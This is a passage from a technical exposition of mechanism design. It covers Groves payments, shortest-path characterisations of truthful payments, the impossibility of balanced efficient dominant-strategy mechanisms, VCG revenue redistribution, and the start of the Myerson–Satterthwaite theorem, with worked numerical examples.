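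$$h_i(t_{-i})=\min_{t_i'\in T_i}W(t_i',t_{-i}).$$

Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, call this the weakest-type rule and credit it to Krishna and Perry. At every profile, this rule collects at least as much from each agent as any other voluntary Groves rule does.

### When no other payments work

A designer who uses Groves payments can choose only the pivot terms. Whether any other payments make an efficient rule DSIC depends on which types are possible. Green and Laffont (1977) proved that none do if an agent may have any valuation of the decisions, or any continuous one. Walker (1978) showed the same for concave valuations.

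Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, obtained both results from a weaker premise, that each agent's set of types is smoothly connected. This means any type can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. Along the way, the value of each decision must have a derivative, and the derivatives must stay within a common bound for the decisions the rule chooses. Any convex set of valuations qualifies, because a weighted average can shift gradually from one valuation to another. The simplest case is a buyer whose value may be any number between 0 and 1.

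Any payment rule can be written in the Groves form if $h_i$ may also depend on agent $i$'s own report. At every point on a path from one type to another, the honest report maximises the total value, because the decision rule is efficient. It also maximises the total value minus $h_i$, because this is the agent's utility and the mechanism is truthful. If both are smooth functions of the report, both have zero slope at the honest report, and so does their difference, $h_i$. Since this is true all along the path, $h_i$ is constant there and the payments are Groves payments, as the theorem states. Holmström's proof reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the decision changes smoothly.

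Holmström gives an example that shows why the smoothness premise matters. The value of each decision has a single kink as the agent's type varies, so even a small lie reduces total value in proportion to the size of the lie. A small extra payment proportional to the agent's own report is then too small to make lying profitable, so the mechanism remains DSIC although its payments are no longer Groves payments.

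Holmström regarded uniqueness as bad news because Groves payments need not sum to zero, and narrowing the set of valuations usually does not solve this problem. A similar theorem holds for BIC when types are independent, but the payments have to match Groves payments only on average. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) addresses the same question for agents whose private information changes over time.

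The uniqueness theorem's connectedness premise fails when there are finitely many types. If a buyer's value is either 1 or 3, no path of possible values connects the two. The other premises hold, since utility is still value minus payment and the decision rule is still efficient. It also doesn't matter whether the number of decisions is finite. Prasad and colleagues state the theorem for a finite set of decisions and require only that each agent's possible types form a connected set once the others' reports are known.

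Disconnected type sets also arise without rounding. Prasad and colleagues mention a developer who wants a site in San Francisco or one in New York but not both, and a bidder who will offer either at least $5 million for a package or nothing. They also mention "click-box" auctions, in which the US Federal Communications Commission let bidders raise their bids only by fixed increments.

Their auction of two items, A and B, shows how much money Groves payments can leave uncollected. Bidder 1 wants exactly one of the items and values it at 4 or more, but the auctioneer does not know which. Bidder 2 offers 3 for B, and bidder 3 offers 1 for A. Suppose bidder 1 reports a value of 5 for A. The efficient decision gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2.

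Clarke's rule charges bidder 1 $4-3=1$, the total the others could have had less the total they get. The weakest type of bidder 1 values B at 4, for a total of $4+1=5$, so the weakest-type rule charges $5-3=2$. The auctioneer could instead charge bidder 1 a flat 4 for whichever item it wants. The bidder always wins that item and values it at 4 or more, so it has no reason to lie or to stay away. The flat price is truthful, voluntary and efficient, and it collects twice as much as the best voluntary Groves rule.

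### Truthful payments as shortest paths

To describe all truthful payments, including those that Groves' formula misses, fix one agent and the reports of the others. Draw a node for each of the agent's types, and from each type $s$ draw an arrow to each other type $t$, with length

$$\ell(s,t)=v_i(\varphi(t,t_{-i});t)-v_i(\varphi(s,t_{-i});t).$$

The length is the difference between what type $t$ gets from the decision by being honest and by claiming to be $s$. Writing $\tau(t)$ for the payment of type $t$, the DSIC constraint is

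$$\tau(t)-\tau(s)\le \ell(s,t).$$

So type $t$ may pay more when it reports truthfully than when it lies, but only by as much as it values the resulting decision more. A length can be negative, and then the type must pay less when it reports truthfully than when it lies.

In *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004) give a theorem, which they attribute to Rochet (1987), that payments making a decision rule DSIC exist exactly when no cycle of arrows has negative total length. If such payments exist, adding the constraints around any cycle cancels the payments and leaves zero on the left, so the cycle's length is at least zero. A negative cycle therefore certifies infeasibility, with weight 1 on each of its constraints. For example, suppose a rule sells an object to a buyer with value 1 but not to a buyer with value 3. The arrow from 1 to 3 has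 length $0-3=-3$ and the arrow back has length $1-0=1$, so the cycle has length −2 and no prices can make the rule truthful.

If there is no negative cycle, the designer can pick any type as a starting point and charge each type the length of the shortest path from the starting point to that type. These payments satisfy every constraint because the shortest path to $t$ cannot be longer than the shortest path to $s$ followed by the arrow from $s$ to $t$.

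An efficient rule always passes the test. At the profile where agent $i$ has type $t$, the chosen decision gives at least as high a total as the decision for $s$ would. Moving the other agents' values to the right-hand side turns this into

$$\ell(s,t)\ \ge\ \sum_{j\ne i}v_j(\varphi(s,t_{-i});t_j)-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(\varphi(t,t_{-i});t_j).$$

Around a cycle, each sum on the right appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total length is at least zero. For some sets of types, checking cycles of only two types is enough even for inefficient rules. Gui and colleagues prove this when an agent may assign any values to the decisions, but it is not true in general.

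The graph also shows whether the payments are unique. *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2008) proves that they are unique, up to a constant that may depend on the others' reports, exactly when the shortest distances there and back between any two nodes sum to zero. Suppose a buyer's value is 1 or 3 and a seller reports a cost of 2, so the buyer trades only if the value is 3. The distance from 1 to 3 is 3 and the distance back is −1, so the buyer may pay anywhere from 1 to 3 more when trading than when not trading. Groves payments set this difference at 2, the seller's reported cost.

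Now suppose the buyer's value might also be 1.9 or 2.1. Of these two types, only 2.1 trades. The shortest path from 1 to 3 now runs through 2.1 and has length 2.1, while the path back runs through 1.9 and has length −1.9. Adding types ever closer to 2 narrows the range to the single value 2, leaving only the Groves payments. A finite set of types does not always leave a range of possible payments. When the seller's cost is 0, both of the original buyer types trade, so the distances between them are zero in both directions and they must pay the same price.

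### The smallest outlay at every profile

Kinoshita and colleagues use these graphs to find the payments that cost the mediator least. They add a node for staying out, with an arrow to each type $t$ of length $v_i(\varphi(t,t_{-i});t)$. This turns ex post IR into one more set of arrows, since type $t$ may pay at most what the decision is worth to it. When the reports come in, the algorithm takes the following steps for each agent:

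1. Hold the others' reports fixed, and find the efficient decision for every type that the agent could have reported.
2. Use these decisions to compute the lengths of the arrows.
3. Charge the agent the length of the shortest path from the staying-out node to the type it reported. If the length is negative, pay the agent that amount.

The resulting payments are DSIC and ex post IR because shortest distances satisfy every arrow's constraint. For a given decision rule, no voluntary DSIC mechanism can collect more from any agent at any profile. Under any such mechanism, the first type on the shortest path to the reported type pays at most the length of the first arrow, and each later type pays at most the previous type's payment plus the length of the arrow between them. The reported type therefore pays at most the length of the whole path, which is what the algorithm charges.

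This is stronger than minimising the average outlay, so the mediator needs no prior. It is possible because DSIC and ex post IR never link the payments of two agents, or the payments of one agent at different reports by the others. The mediator can therefore solve each small problem separately. BIC would link these payments through averages, and exact balance would link them through the budget equation.

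Maximising one type's payment subject to the arrows is a linear program, and its dual is the problem of sending one unit of flow from the staying-out node to that type along the shortest path. The five inequalities that ruled out a DSIC mechanism without a deficit in the two-by-two trade consist of two such paths and a budget constraint. The buyer's path runs from staying out through value 1 to value 3 and has length 1. The seller's runs from staying out through cost 2 to cost 0 and has length −2.

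In the auction with two items, the algorithm finds the flat price of 4. Prasad and colleagues extend the shortest-path method to arbitrary sets of types and show what happens when the auctioneer knows less about the bidder. Suppose bidder 1 might value A at 4 and B at 5. The efficient decision still gives this bidder A, because bidder 2 wants B. But with both items priced at 4, the bidder would gain 1 by posing as a type that wins B, so the price of A has to fall to 3.

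Kinoshita and colleagues require the set of types to be finite and known, but they allow infinitely many decisions. In one of their examples, an organiser can place an event anywhere along a line and wants to minimise the guests' total travel costs. The organiser has to refund those costs without encouraging guests to lie about where they live. Another example is an auction of one item with a fixed list of permitted bids, where the winner pays the lowest permitted bid that would still have won. Suppose the only possible values in the painting auction are 4, 7 and 10. If ties go to the first bidder, it pays 7, as in Vickrey's auction. If ties go to the second bidder, the first has to bid 10 to win and pays 10, while the weakest-type rule still charges 7.

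Ties can affect the outlay because the algorithm takes the efficient decision rule as given. In another example from the same paper, agent A has two possible types and agent B has one:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, type 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, type 2 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The efficient decision is $X_1$ for type 1, while $X_2$ and $X_3$ tie for type 2. If the mediator chooses $X_2$ for type 2, it has to pay type 2 an amount of 2 to take part. Type 1 could collect this money without loss by reporting type 2, so the mediator must pay type 1 an amount of 1 on top of the value of 1 that it gets from $X_1$. If the mediator chooses $X_3$ instead, type 2 needs no compensation and the mediator can charge type 1 an amount of 1. When A has type 2, the mediator pays out 2 either way, because under $X_3$ it has to compensate B. A designer should therefore compare the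 ways of breaking ties when the efficient decisions are not unique.

The algorithm never has to list all the report profiles. With 16 agents and 16 types each, there are more than $10^{19}$ profiles, but computing the payments at any one of them requires at most 256 efficient decisions and 16 shortest-path calculations. If even one efficient decision is hard to find, that step may take up most of the running time.

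Kinoshita and colleagues compared their algorithm with the weakest-type rule on random problems with up to 32 agents, 256 decisions and 16 types per agent. They drew every type's value for every decision independently from the whole numbers between −100 and 100, then drew the agents' actual types at random. Both methods used the same efficient decisions. The shortest-path payments cost the mediator strictly less in 91.1% of cases with 8 agents, 88.3% with 16 and 84.9% with 32. Each calculation took less than a second on a laptop.

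The algorithm was also cheaper more often when values covered a wider range. With 16 agents, it was strictly cheaper in 71.6% of cases when values were only −1, 0 or 1, and in 90.2% when they ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. The average saving tended to grow with the number of agents and decisions, and was largest for an intermediate number of types. This fits the theory, because an agent with a single type has nothing to hide and gets zero utility under both rules, while more types create more short paths.

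These percentages measure how often the algorithm saves money, not how often it avoids a deficit. Independent random values also leave wide, irregular gaps between an agent's types, and Groves payments probably do badly with such gaps, so the saving may well be small in a market where the possible values form a fine grid of prices.

### Groves payments and shortest paths in the two-by-two trade

The trade with two types on each side is small enough to fully compare the best voluntary Groves payments with the shortest-path payments. The efficient totals are $W(1,0)=1$, $W(3,0)=3$, $W(1,2)=0$ and $W(3,2)=1$. The weakest types are a buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 2, so the buyer's pivot term is 1 when the seller reports 0 and 0 otherwise, and the seller's pivot term is 1 when the buyer reports 3 and 0 otherwise.

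| Value, cost | Groves: buyer pays | Groves: seller receives | Groves: mediator | Shortest path: buyer pays | Shortest path: seller receives | Shortest path: mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Groves payments lose 1 at $(3,0)$ and break even elsewhere, so their average loss is $qr$, where $q$ is the probability that the buyer's value is 3 and $r$ is the probability that the seller's cost is 0. The shortest-path payments have an average surplus of $q+r-3qr$, as shown in the earlier treatment of this trade. At $q=r=\tfrac12$, the Groves payments lose $\tfrac14$ on average and the shortest-path payments earn $\tfrac14$.

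The two rules differ only at $(1,0)$ and $(3,2)$. Under the Groves payments, the buyer at $(3,2)$ pays the seller's cost of 2, although this buyer would pay 3 and a buyer with value 1 would not want the object even at 2. At $(1,0)$, the seller receives the buyer's value of 1, although a seller with no cost would accept a payment of 0.

Suppose a program assumes Groves payments and searches only for pivot terms that satisfy ex post IR and avoid an average loss. It is infeasible whenever $q$ and $r$ are both positive, because even the best pivot terms lose $qr$. Weakening participation to interim IR does not help, since the weakest types are the same whatever the other side reports. Yet DSIC payments without an average loss exist whenever $q+r\ge 3qr$, so the certificate of infeasibility applies only to Groves payments. To prove that no DSIC mechanism exists, the program must treat the payment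 at each report profile as a free variable, or the types must meet the premises of a uniqueness theorem.

The mediator can count on the extra money only when the types are truly discrete, as with permitted bids or indivisible projects. If the seller's cost is 2 and the buyer's value is 2.5, which is not on the list of types, the buyer refuses the shortest-path price of 3 and the trade is lost. At the Groves price of 2, the trade would have gone ahead.

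## Dominant strategies against an exactly balanced budget

Groves payments cost the mediator money in the two-by-two trade and earn money in Vickrey's auction. On rich type sets, no choice of pivot terms makes the payments sum to exactly zero. If agents may have any valuations of the decisions, no mechanism is efficient, DSIC and balanced at every report. Nath and Sandholm attribute this theorem to Green and Laffont (1979). Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit Hurwicz and Walker with separate proofs. The theorem does not assume that participation is voluntary, so it holds even if the mediator can force everyone to take part.

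### A test for exact balance

Under Groves payments, each agent's value enters the payments of the $n-1$ other agents. The payments therefore sum to

$$\sum_i\tau_i(t)=\sum_i h_i(t_{-i})-(n-1)\,W(t),$$

where $W(t)$ is the total value of the efficient decision. For this to be zero at every profile, $W$ must split into terms that each omit one agent's report.

With two agents, the condition is $W(t_1,t_2)=h_1(t_2)+h_2(t_1)$. Take any two types for each agent, which gives a block of four profiles. Add $W$ at two opposite corners and subtract it at the other two. Each pivot term then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so this alternating sum must be zero. In the two-by-two trade it is

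$$W(3,0)+W(1,2)-W(1,0)-W(3,2)=3+0-1-1=1.$$

Raising the buyer's value from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the total when the seller's cost is 0, but only 1 when the cost is 2. The total therefore can't be the sum of one term that depends only on the buyer's value and another that depends only on the seller's cost, because the increase would then be the same in both cases.

So no pivot terms balance the budget at all four profiles. If the buyer's value can be any number from 1 to 3 and the seller's cost any number from 0 to 2, only Groves payments make the efficient rule DSIC, so no efficient DSIC mechanism balances the budget exactly. In the certificate, the budget equations have weight 1 at $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ and weight −1 at $(1,0)$ and $(3,2)$, and every participation constraint has weight 0.

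The test extends to any number of agents. Yi, Wang and Li (2018), in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments*, use a version that they credit to Walker. It takes two types for each agent, which gives $2^n$ profiles. A profile gets a plus sign if an even number of agents have their second type, and a minus sign otherwise. Switching agent $i$'s type flips the sign but leaves $h_i$ unchanged, so the pivot terms cancel in pairs in the signed sum. Balance therefore requires the signed sum of $W$ to be zero however the two types are chosen.

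Their proof uses a project that goes ahead only if everyone wants it. Suppose three neighbours are considering a playground, and each values it at 1 or −3. Building it is efficient only if all three values are 1, so $W$ is 3 at that profile and 0 at the other seven. The signed sum is 3, which rules out exact balance if the neighbours' values can be any numbers.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on the money left over. The signed sum of the mediator's surplus is $-(n-1)\times 3=-6$. If the mediator never loses money, its surpluses at the four profiles with an odd number of opponents must add up to at least 6, so in at least one of them it collects at least 1.5 from neighbours who get no playground. Clarke's rule collects 2 from the opponent when there is exactly one, and nothing otherwise.

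If all the values were 1,000 times as large, the mediator would have to collect at least 1,500 in at least one case. Yi and colleagues conclude that, when valuations are unrestricted, no efficient DSIC mechanism that avoids deficits can keep its surplus below a fixed limit. They also prove this for limits that vary with the agents' values for the chosen decision. Those values are all zero whenever the playground is not built, so the limit stays the same while the surplus grows.

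Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, shows that in a broad class of problems every DSIC mechanism misses the optimum "virtually everywhere", rather than only at a few profiles. An outcome is not optimal if money leaves the group, because the agents could have shared it.

Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extend the result to exchange economies, where people trade several goods and money need not have a constant value. They assume that the mechanism is continuous and that the participants do not divide into groups with no conflicts of interest between them. The mechanism then fails on an open and dense set of preference profiles. This means that there is a failure arbitrarily close to any profile, and that each failure persists if preferences change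 by a small enough amount. The loss from these failures can still be tiny, because being open and dense does not limit its size.

### Type sets that escape

The impossibility result does not apply to the two-by-two trade because its types are finite. The fixed price of 1.5 is efficient, DSIC and balanced at every report. Its payments are not Groves payments, so the alternating sum does not rule it out.

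But having finitely many types does not always avoid the impossibility. Add a buyer type with value 1.8 and a seller type with cost 1.2, and suppose that some mechanism is efficient, DSIC and balanced. A buyer facing cost 0 trades whether the value is 1 or 3, so both types must pay the same amount. Likewise, a seller facing value 3 must receive the same amount whether the cost is 0 or 2. Since the buyer pays what the seller receives, a single price $p$ applies at $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,2)$. Let $z$ be the amount the buyer pays the seller at $(1,2)$, where they do not trade.

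A buyer with value 1.8 does not trade with a seller whose cost is 2, and so also pays $z$. This buyer gains by claiming 3 unless $p-z$ is at least 1.8. A seller with cost 1.2 does not trade with a buyer whose value is 1, and so also receives $z$. This seller gains by claiming 0 unless $p-z$ is at most 1.2. No payments satisfy both conditions. With the original types, $p-z$ only had to be between 1 and 2, which left room for the fixed price.

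Some problems allow efficient decisions, dominant strategies and an exactly balanced budget even with a continuum of types. In a trivial case, everyone always agrees on the best decision, so the mediator can choose it without any payments. Laffont and Maskin study less trivial cases, in which a group chooses the level $K$ of a public good and types vary smoothly. Their condition for balance is equivalent to requiring that the mixed partial derivative of $W$, taken once with respect to every agent's type, is zero. With two agents, this condition always fails if total value is strictly concave in $K$ and each agent can always change the chosen level by changing its report.

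Three or more agents can meet it if agent $i$ values level $K$ at $t_iK-K^2/2$, a case that Laffont and Maskin credit to Groves and Loeb. The efficient level is the average of the types, and the total value is

$$W(t)=\frac{(t_1+\dots+t_n)^2}{2n}.$$

Expanding the square gives terms that involve at most two agents, so with three or more agents, each term leaves out at least one of them. For example, if the types are 1, 2 and 6, the group chooses level 3. With suitable pivot terms, the third agent pays 13/6, of which the first receives 2/6 and the second 11/6.

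If agent $i$ instead values level $K$ at $K-t_iK^2$, the maximum total value is $n^2/(4\sum_i t_i)$, which does not split for any number of agents. Laffont and Maskin found several other families that fail and conjectured that the earlier quadratic family is the only nontrivial exception in their model.

Groves payments can also balance the budget in sequencing problems, where agents wait their turn, for the same reason as in the quadratic case. Suppose each person needs an hour at a counter and has a private cost per hour of waiting. Serving people in decreasing order of cost is efficient. In each pair, the person with the lower cost waits an hour for the other, so the total waiting cost is the sum over all pairs of the smaller of their two costs. With three or more people, each term in this sum leaves out somebody's cost, so the budget can balance. If the costs are 5, 3 and 1, for example,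 the first person in line can pay 3 to the last, while the middle one pays nothing. With only two people, the budget cannot balance because the smaller cost cannot be written as a sum of terms that each depend on only one person's cost.

### Returning the surplus of an auction

The impossibility also applies to an auction of a single item. If every bidder's value is 0 or 1, $W$ is 1 at every profile except the one where all values are 0, where it is 0. The signs over the whole block sum to zero, so the signed sum of $W$ is −1 for any number of bidders.

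This does no harm in an ordinary auction, because the seller reports nothing and can keep the money. But suppose four heirs have inherited a painting and value it at 10, 8, 6 and 4. Vickrey's auction gives it to the first heir for 8. With no seller to receive the 8, the money leaves the family, and the heirs together keep only 2 of the painting's value of 10.

One compromise keeps efficiency and DSIC and returns as much of the surplus as possible to the bidders. *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions* (Guo and Conitzer, 2009) and *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects* (Moulin, 2009) independently derive the refunds with the best worst-case guarantee. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2018) explores another compromise, which balances the budget exactly but sometimes gives the object to a bidder who doesn't value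 it most.

The obvious refund, an equal share of the revenue (2 for each heir), fails because bidders can raise their own refunds by bidding higher, as Guo (2009) explains in a lecture with the same title as the joint paper. The second heir could bid 9.90 instead of 8, still lose the auction, and receive 2.475.

To keep the auction truthful, each bidder's refund must depend only on the others' bids. Such a refund amounts to lowering the bidder's pivot term. The Bailey–Cavallo refund gives each of the $n$ bidders $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others.

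| Heir's value | Others' bids | Refund | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8, 6, 4 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10 − 8 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| 8 | 10, 6, 4 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10, 8, 4 | 8/4 = 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 6 | 8/4 = 2 | 2 |

The auction collects 8 and returns 7. It cannot return more than it collects, because removing a bidder cannot raise the second-highest bid, so no refund exceeds $1/n$ of the revenue. The worst case is when only two bidders want the item. If the bids are 10, 8, 0 and 0, the first two bidders get no refund and the others get 2 each, so only half of the revenue comes back. With $n$ bidders, the auction always returns at least $1-2/n$ of the revenue.

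### The best guaranteed refund as a linear program

Bailey–Cavallo refunds use only one of the others' bids. A linear refund can use all of them. If $s_1\ge\dots\ge s_{n-1}$ are the others' bids in decreasing order, it has the form

$$c_0+c_1s_1+\dots+c_{n-1}s_{n-1},$$

with the same coefficients for every bidder. The designer chooses the coefficients to maximise $k$, the share of revenue that the mechanism returns in the worst case. At every possible list of bids, no refund may be negative, and the refunds must add up to at least $k$ times the revenue and at most all of it. The program has $n+1$ variables but infinitely many constraints.

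To reduce the constraints to a finite number, note first that $c_0$ must be zero, because there is no revenue to return when all bids are zero. Next, any list of bids in decreasing order is a weighted sum of lists of ones followed by zeros:

$$(10,8,6,4)=2(1,0,0,0)+2(1,1,0,0)+2(1,1,1,0)+4(1,1,1,1).$$

The weights are never negative, and the same weights express the revenue and the refunds for the original list as sums of the revenue and the refunds for the simple lists. Therefore, if the constraints hold for the lists of ones and zeros, they hold for every list of bids.

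Let $f_j=c_1+\dots+c_j$ be the refund of a bidder when $j$ of the others bid 1 and the rest bid 0. If $j$ bidders in total bid 1, each of them faces $j-1$ ones, and each of the remaining $n-j$ bidders faces $j$ ones. The refunds therefore add up to

$$R_j=j\,f_{j-1}+(n-j)\,f_j.$$

The revenue is 1 if at least two bidders bid 1, and otherwise 0, which forces $f_0=f_1=0$. What remains is the finite program

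$$\text{maximise } k\quad\text{subject to}\quad k\le R_j\le 1\ \ (j=2,\dots,n),\qquad f_j\ge 0.$$

With four bidders, the totals are $R_2=2f_2$, $R_3=3f_2+f_3$ and $R_4=4f_3$. The best solution sets $R_2=R_4=k$ and $R_3=1$, which gives $k=\tfrac47$, $f_2=\tfrac27$ and $f_3=\tfrac17$. Each bidder then receives $\tfrac27$ of the second-highest bid among the others, minus $\tfrac17$ of the third-highest. To check that no refunds guarantee more, note that

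$$1\ \ge\ R_3=\tfrac32R_2+\tfrac14R_4\ \ge\ \left(\tfrac32+\tfrac14\right)k=\tfrac74k.$$

The alternating sum from the impossibility proof gives the bound for any number of bidders. Each refund omits the recipient's own bid, just as a pivot term does, so the signed sum of all refunds over the $2^n$ profiles of ones and zeros is zero. Since $\binom nj$ of these profiles contain exactly $j$ ones, this means

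$$\sum_{j=2,4,\dots}\binom nj R_j=\sum_{j=3,5,\dots}\binom nj R_j.$$

The coefficients on the left add up to $2^{n-1}-1$ and those on the right to $2^{n-1}-n$. Every $R_j$ lies between $k$ and 1, so $(2^{n-1}-1)\,k\le 2^{n-1}-n$, or

$$k\le 1-\frac{n-1}{2^{n-1}-1}.$$

Setting $R_j=k$ for even $j$ and $R_j=1$ for odd $j$ achieves this bound. The argument for the bound doesn't require linear refunds or voluntary participation, so neither using nonlinear refunds nor forcing people to take part can guarantee a larger share.

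In *Optimal Payments in Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Domains*, Naroditskiy, Polukarov and Jennings (2013) generalise the reduction to other objectives and allocation rules. They solve the program at the corner points of the set of possible bids and interpolate the refunds between them. If the item costs something to provide, efficiency requires leaving it unsold when all bids are below the cost, so they split the set of bids at that cost and use a different linear refund in each part.

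The table compares the worst-case shares of revenue returned for a single item.

| Bidders | Bailey–Cavallo | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 83.9% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 98.2% |
| 15 | 86.7% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 99.996% |

When there are many bidders, adding one more roughly halves the share that the best rule fails to return. Neither rule can return anything with only two bidders.

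The rule with the best guarantee can refund less than Bailey–Cavallo for some lists of bids. For the four heirs, it returns $38/7\approx5.43$ of the 8 collected, compared with 7 under Bailey–Cavallo. If values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it also leaves more unreturned on average with four bidders, 0.171 compared with 0.100. The averages are equal with seven bidders, and the rule with the best guarantee leaves less with eight or more. With ten bidders, it leaves 0.008, compared with 0.018. Guo adds that some other rules always return at least as much to every bidder, and sometimes more.

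A group with a reserve fund could also allow small deficits. With four bidders, multiplying the best deficit-free refunds by $14/11$ returns between $8/11$ and $14/11$ of the revenue. The surplus or deficit is then at most 27% of the revenue, compared with a surplus of up to 43% when deficits are forbidden.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Guo and Conitzer measure the money left over as a share of the auction's revenue, while Moulin uses its share of the total value of the efficient decision. For a single item, the two measures have the same worst case, because the leftover does not depend on the highest bid and the revenue equals the item's full value when the top two bids are equal.

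In *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus* (2007), an earlier summary of his results, Moulin objects that revenue can be arbitrarily small compared with the value at stake. If one heir values the painting at 10 and the others at no more than 0.01, losing all the revenue hardly matters. Moulin's measure better shows how much the group loses, while Guo and Conitzer's shows how much of the auction's surplus the refunds recover.

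The choice of measure affects the best rule only when there are several identical items and participation is not voluntary. Suppose three people compete for two items and each wants one. No voluntary rule can improve on the Vickrey auction's worst case, in which all three values are 1 and the two winners each pay 1, losing the entire value. Moulin's best involuntary rule never loses more than 40% of the total value, partly because it charges people who gain nothing. When the values are 1, 0 and 0, for example, the two people with value 0 pay 0.2 each. The Vickrey revenue at those values is zero, so under Guo and Conitzer's measure, no money could be left over.

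The gap between voluntary and involuntary rules can be much larger when items are plentiful. According to Moulin's formulas, with 20 people and 15 items, the worst-case loss is 77% of the total value under the best voluntary rule and 1.1% under the best involuntary rule. Adding people does not solve the problem for voluntary rules if the number of items stays a fixed proportion above half the number of people.

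### Where refunds stop working

These refunds pay people just for bidding. The heir who values the painting at 4 has no chance of winning it but still receives 2 under Bailey–Cavallo, so outsiders would want to register as heirs. The rule suits a fixed group, such as partners who own a firm or the heirs named in a will.

Bidders can also collude. Laffont and Maskin show that in their model a Groves mechanism withstands a joint lie by all agents exactly when its budget balances. The heirs, for example, could agree that only the first will bid above zero, which would keep all 8 in the family. Bailey–Cavallo refunds reduce the gain from this plan to 1, but they also let pairs of heirs gain by colluding. If the second heir bids 9.90 instead of 8, the third heir's refund rises from 2 to 2.475, and the two can share the extra 0.475 at the winner's expense.

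The guarantees also depend on what is for sale. Guo reports that they carry over to identical units if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. If additional units can be worth more, or if bidders want packages of different items, no refund rule guarantees a positive share. In *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Heterogeneous-Item Auctions with Unit Demand*, Guo studies the case in between, where items differ but each bidder wants only one.

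All of these rules return money the auction has already collected. An auction can collect it because the bidders do not own the item and lose nothing by staying out. In a trade, the seller owns the item and must be paid at least its cost. For the two-by-two trade, the best voluntary Groves payments leave no surplus to return, whatever the buyer and seller report.

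## Voluntary participation and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The deficit that Groves payments create in a trade might arise only because truth-telling must be a dominant strategy. As Myerson and Satterthwaite recall, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that are efficient and BIC and need no outside money. Under those mechanisms, however, an agent who knows its own type may expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such mechanism for trade between a buyer and a seller can avoid this problem.

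The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns one seller, who owns an indivisible object, and one potential buyer. The seller's cost $c$ and the buyer's value $v$ are independent, with continuous, positive densities on $[\underline c, \bar c]$ and $[\underline v, \bar v]$ respectively. Both agents are risk neutral with quasi-linear utility. If the interiors of the two intervals overlap, no mechanism is efficient, BIC and interim IR without an outside subsidy, even if the budget only has to balance on average.

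### What the agents must be left with

Let $X_B(v)$ be the probability that a buyer who reports $v$ gets the object, averaged over the seller's honest reports, and let $U_B(v)$ be the average gain of an honest buyer with value $v$. A buyer with value $v$ who claims $v'$ trades as often and pays as much as an honest buyer with value $v'$, but values each purchase at $v-v'$ more. Honesty must be at least as good as this lie, and the same is true with the two values swapped. Together, the two conditions give

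$$(v-v')\,X_B(v')\ \le\ U_B(v)-U_B(v')\ \le\ (v-v')\,X_B(v).$$

So $X_B$ cannot fall as the value rises, and $U_B$ rises at the rate $X_B$. For example, a buyer who trades with probability 0.6 gains about 0.006 more if the value is 0.01 higher. The same reasoning applies to the seller, whose gain rises as the cost falls. With $X_S(c)$ as the seller's probability of trading,

$$U_B(v)=U_B(\underline v)+\int_{\underline v}^{v}X_B(t)\,dt,\qquad U_S(c)=U_S(\bar c)+\int_c^{\bar c}X_S(t)\,dt.$$

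It is enough to check interim IR for the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest cost, since all other types gain at least as much. The integrals depend on when trade occurs, not on the payments. Economists call these gains information rents because the agents receive them for revealing what they know.

Let $F$ and $G$ be the cumulative distributions of cost and value. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value $v$ trades with every seller whose cost is below $v$, so the trade probabilities are $X_B(v)=F(v)$ for the buyer and $X_S(c)=1-G(c)$ for the seller. The buyer's rent grows at rate $F(t)$ as value passes each $t$ in the buyer's interval, and every buyer with a value above $t$ receives this increase. Such buyers have probability $1-G(t)$, so the buyer's average rent is at least the integral of $F(t)(1-G(t))$ over the buyer's interval. Similarly, the seller's average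 rent is at least the integral of the same function over the seller's interval.

The average gain from trade is the integral of this function over all numbers $t$. This is because $v-c$ is the length of the stretch between cost and value, and $F(t)(1-G(t))$ is the probability that $t$ lies in that stretch. Numbers between $\underline v$ and $\bar c$ therefore count once towards the gain but twice towards the rents, and all others that matter count once towards each. The rents exceed the gain by at least

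$$\int_{\underline v}^{\bar c}F(t)\,\bigl(1-G(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

which is positive because both factors are positive wherever the interiors overlap. This is the smallest average subsidy that makes efficient trade possible.

If cost and value are both uniform between 0 and 1, the integral is $\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac16$, which is also the average gain from trade. Whenever the two intervals coincide, each agent's rent equals the entire gain, so the subsidy must equal that gain too.

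### Virtual values

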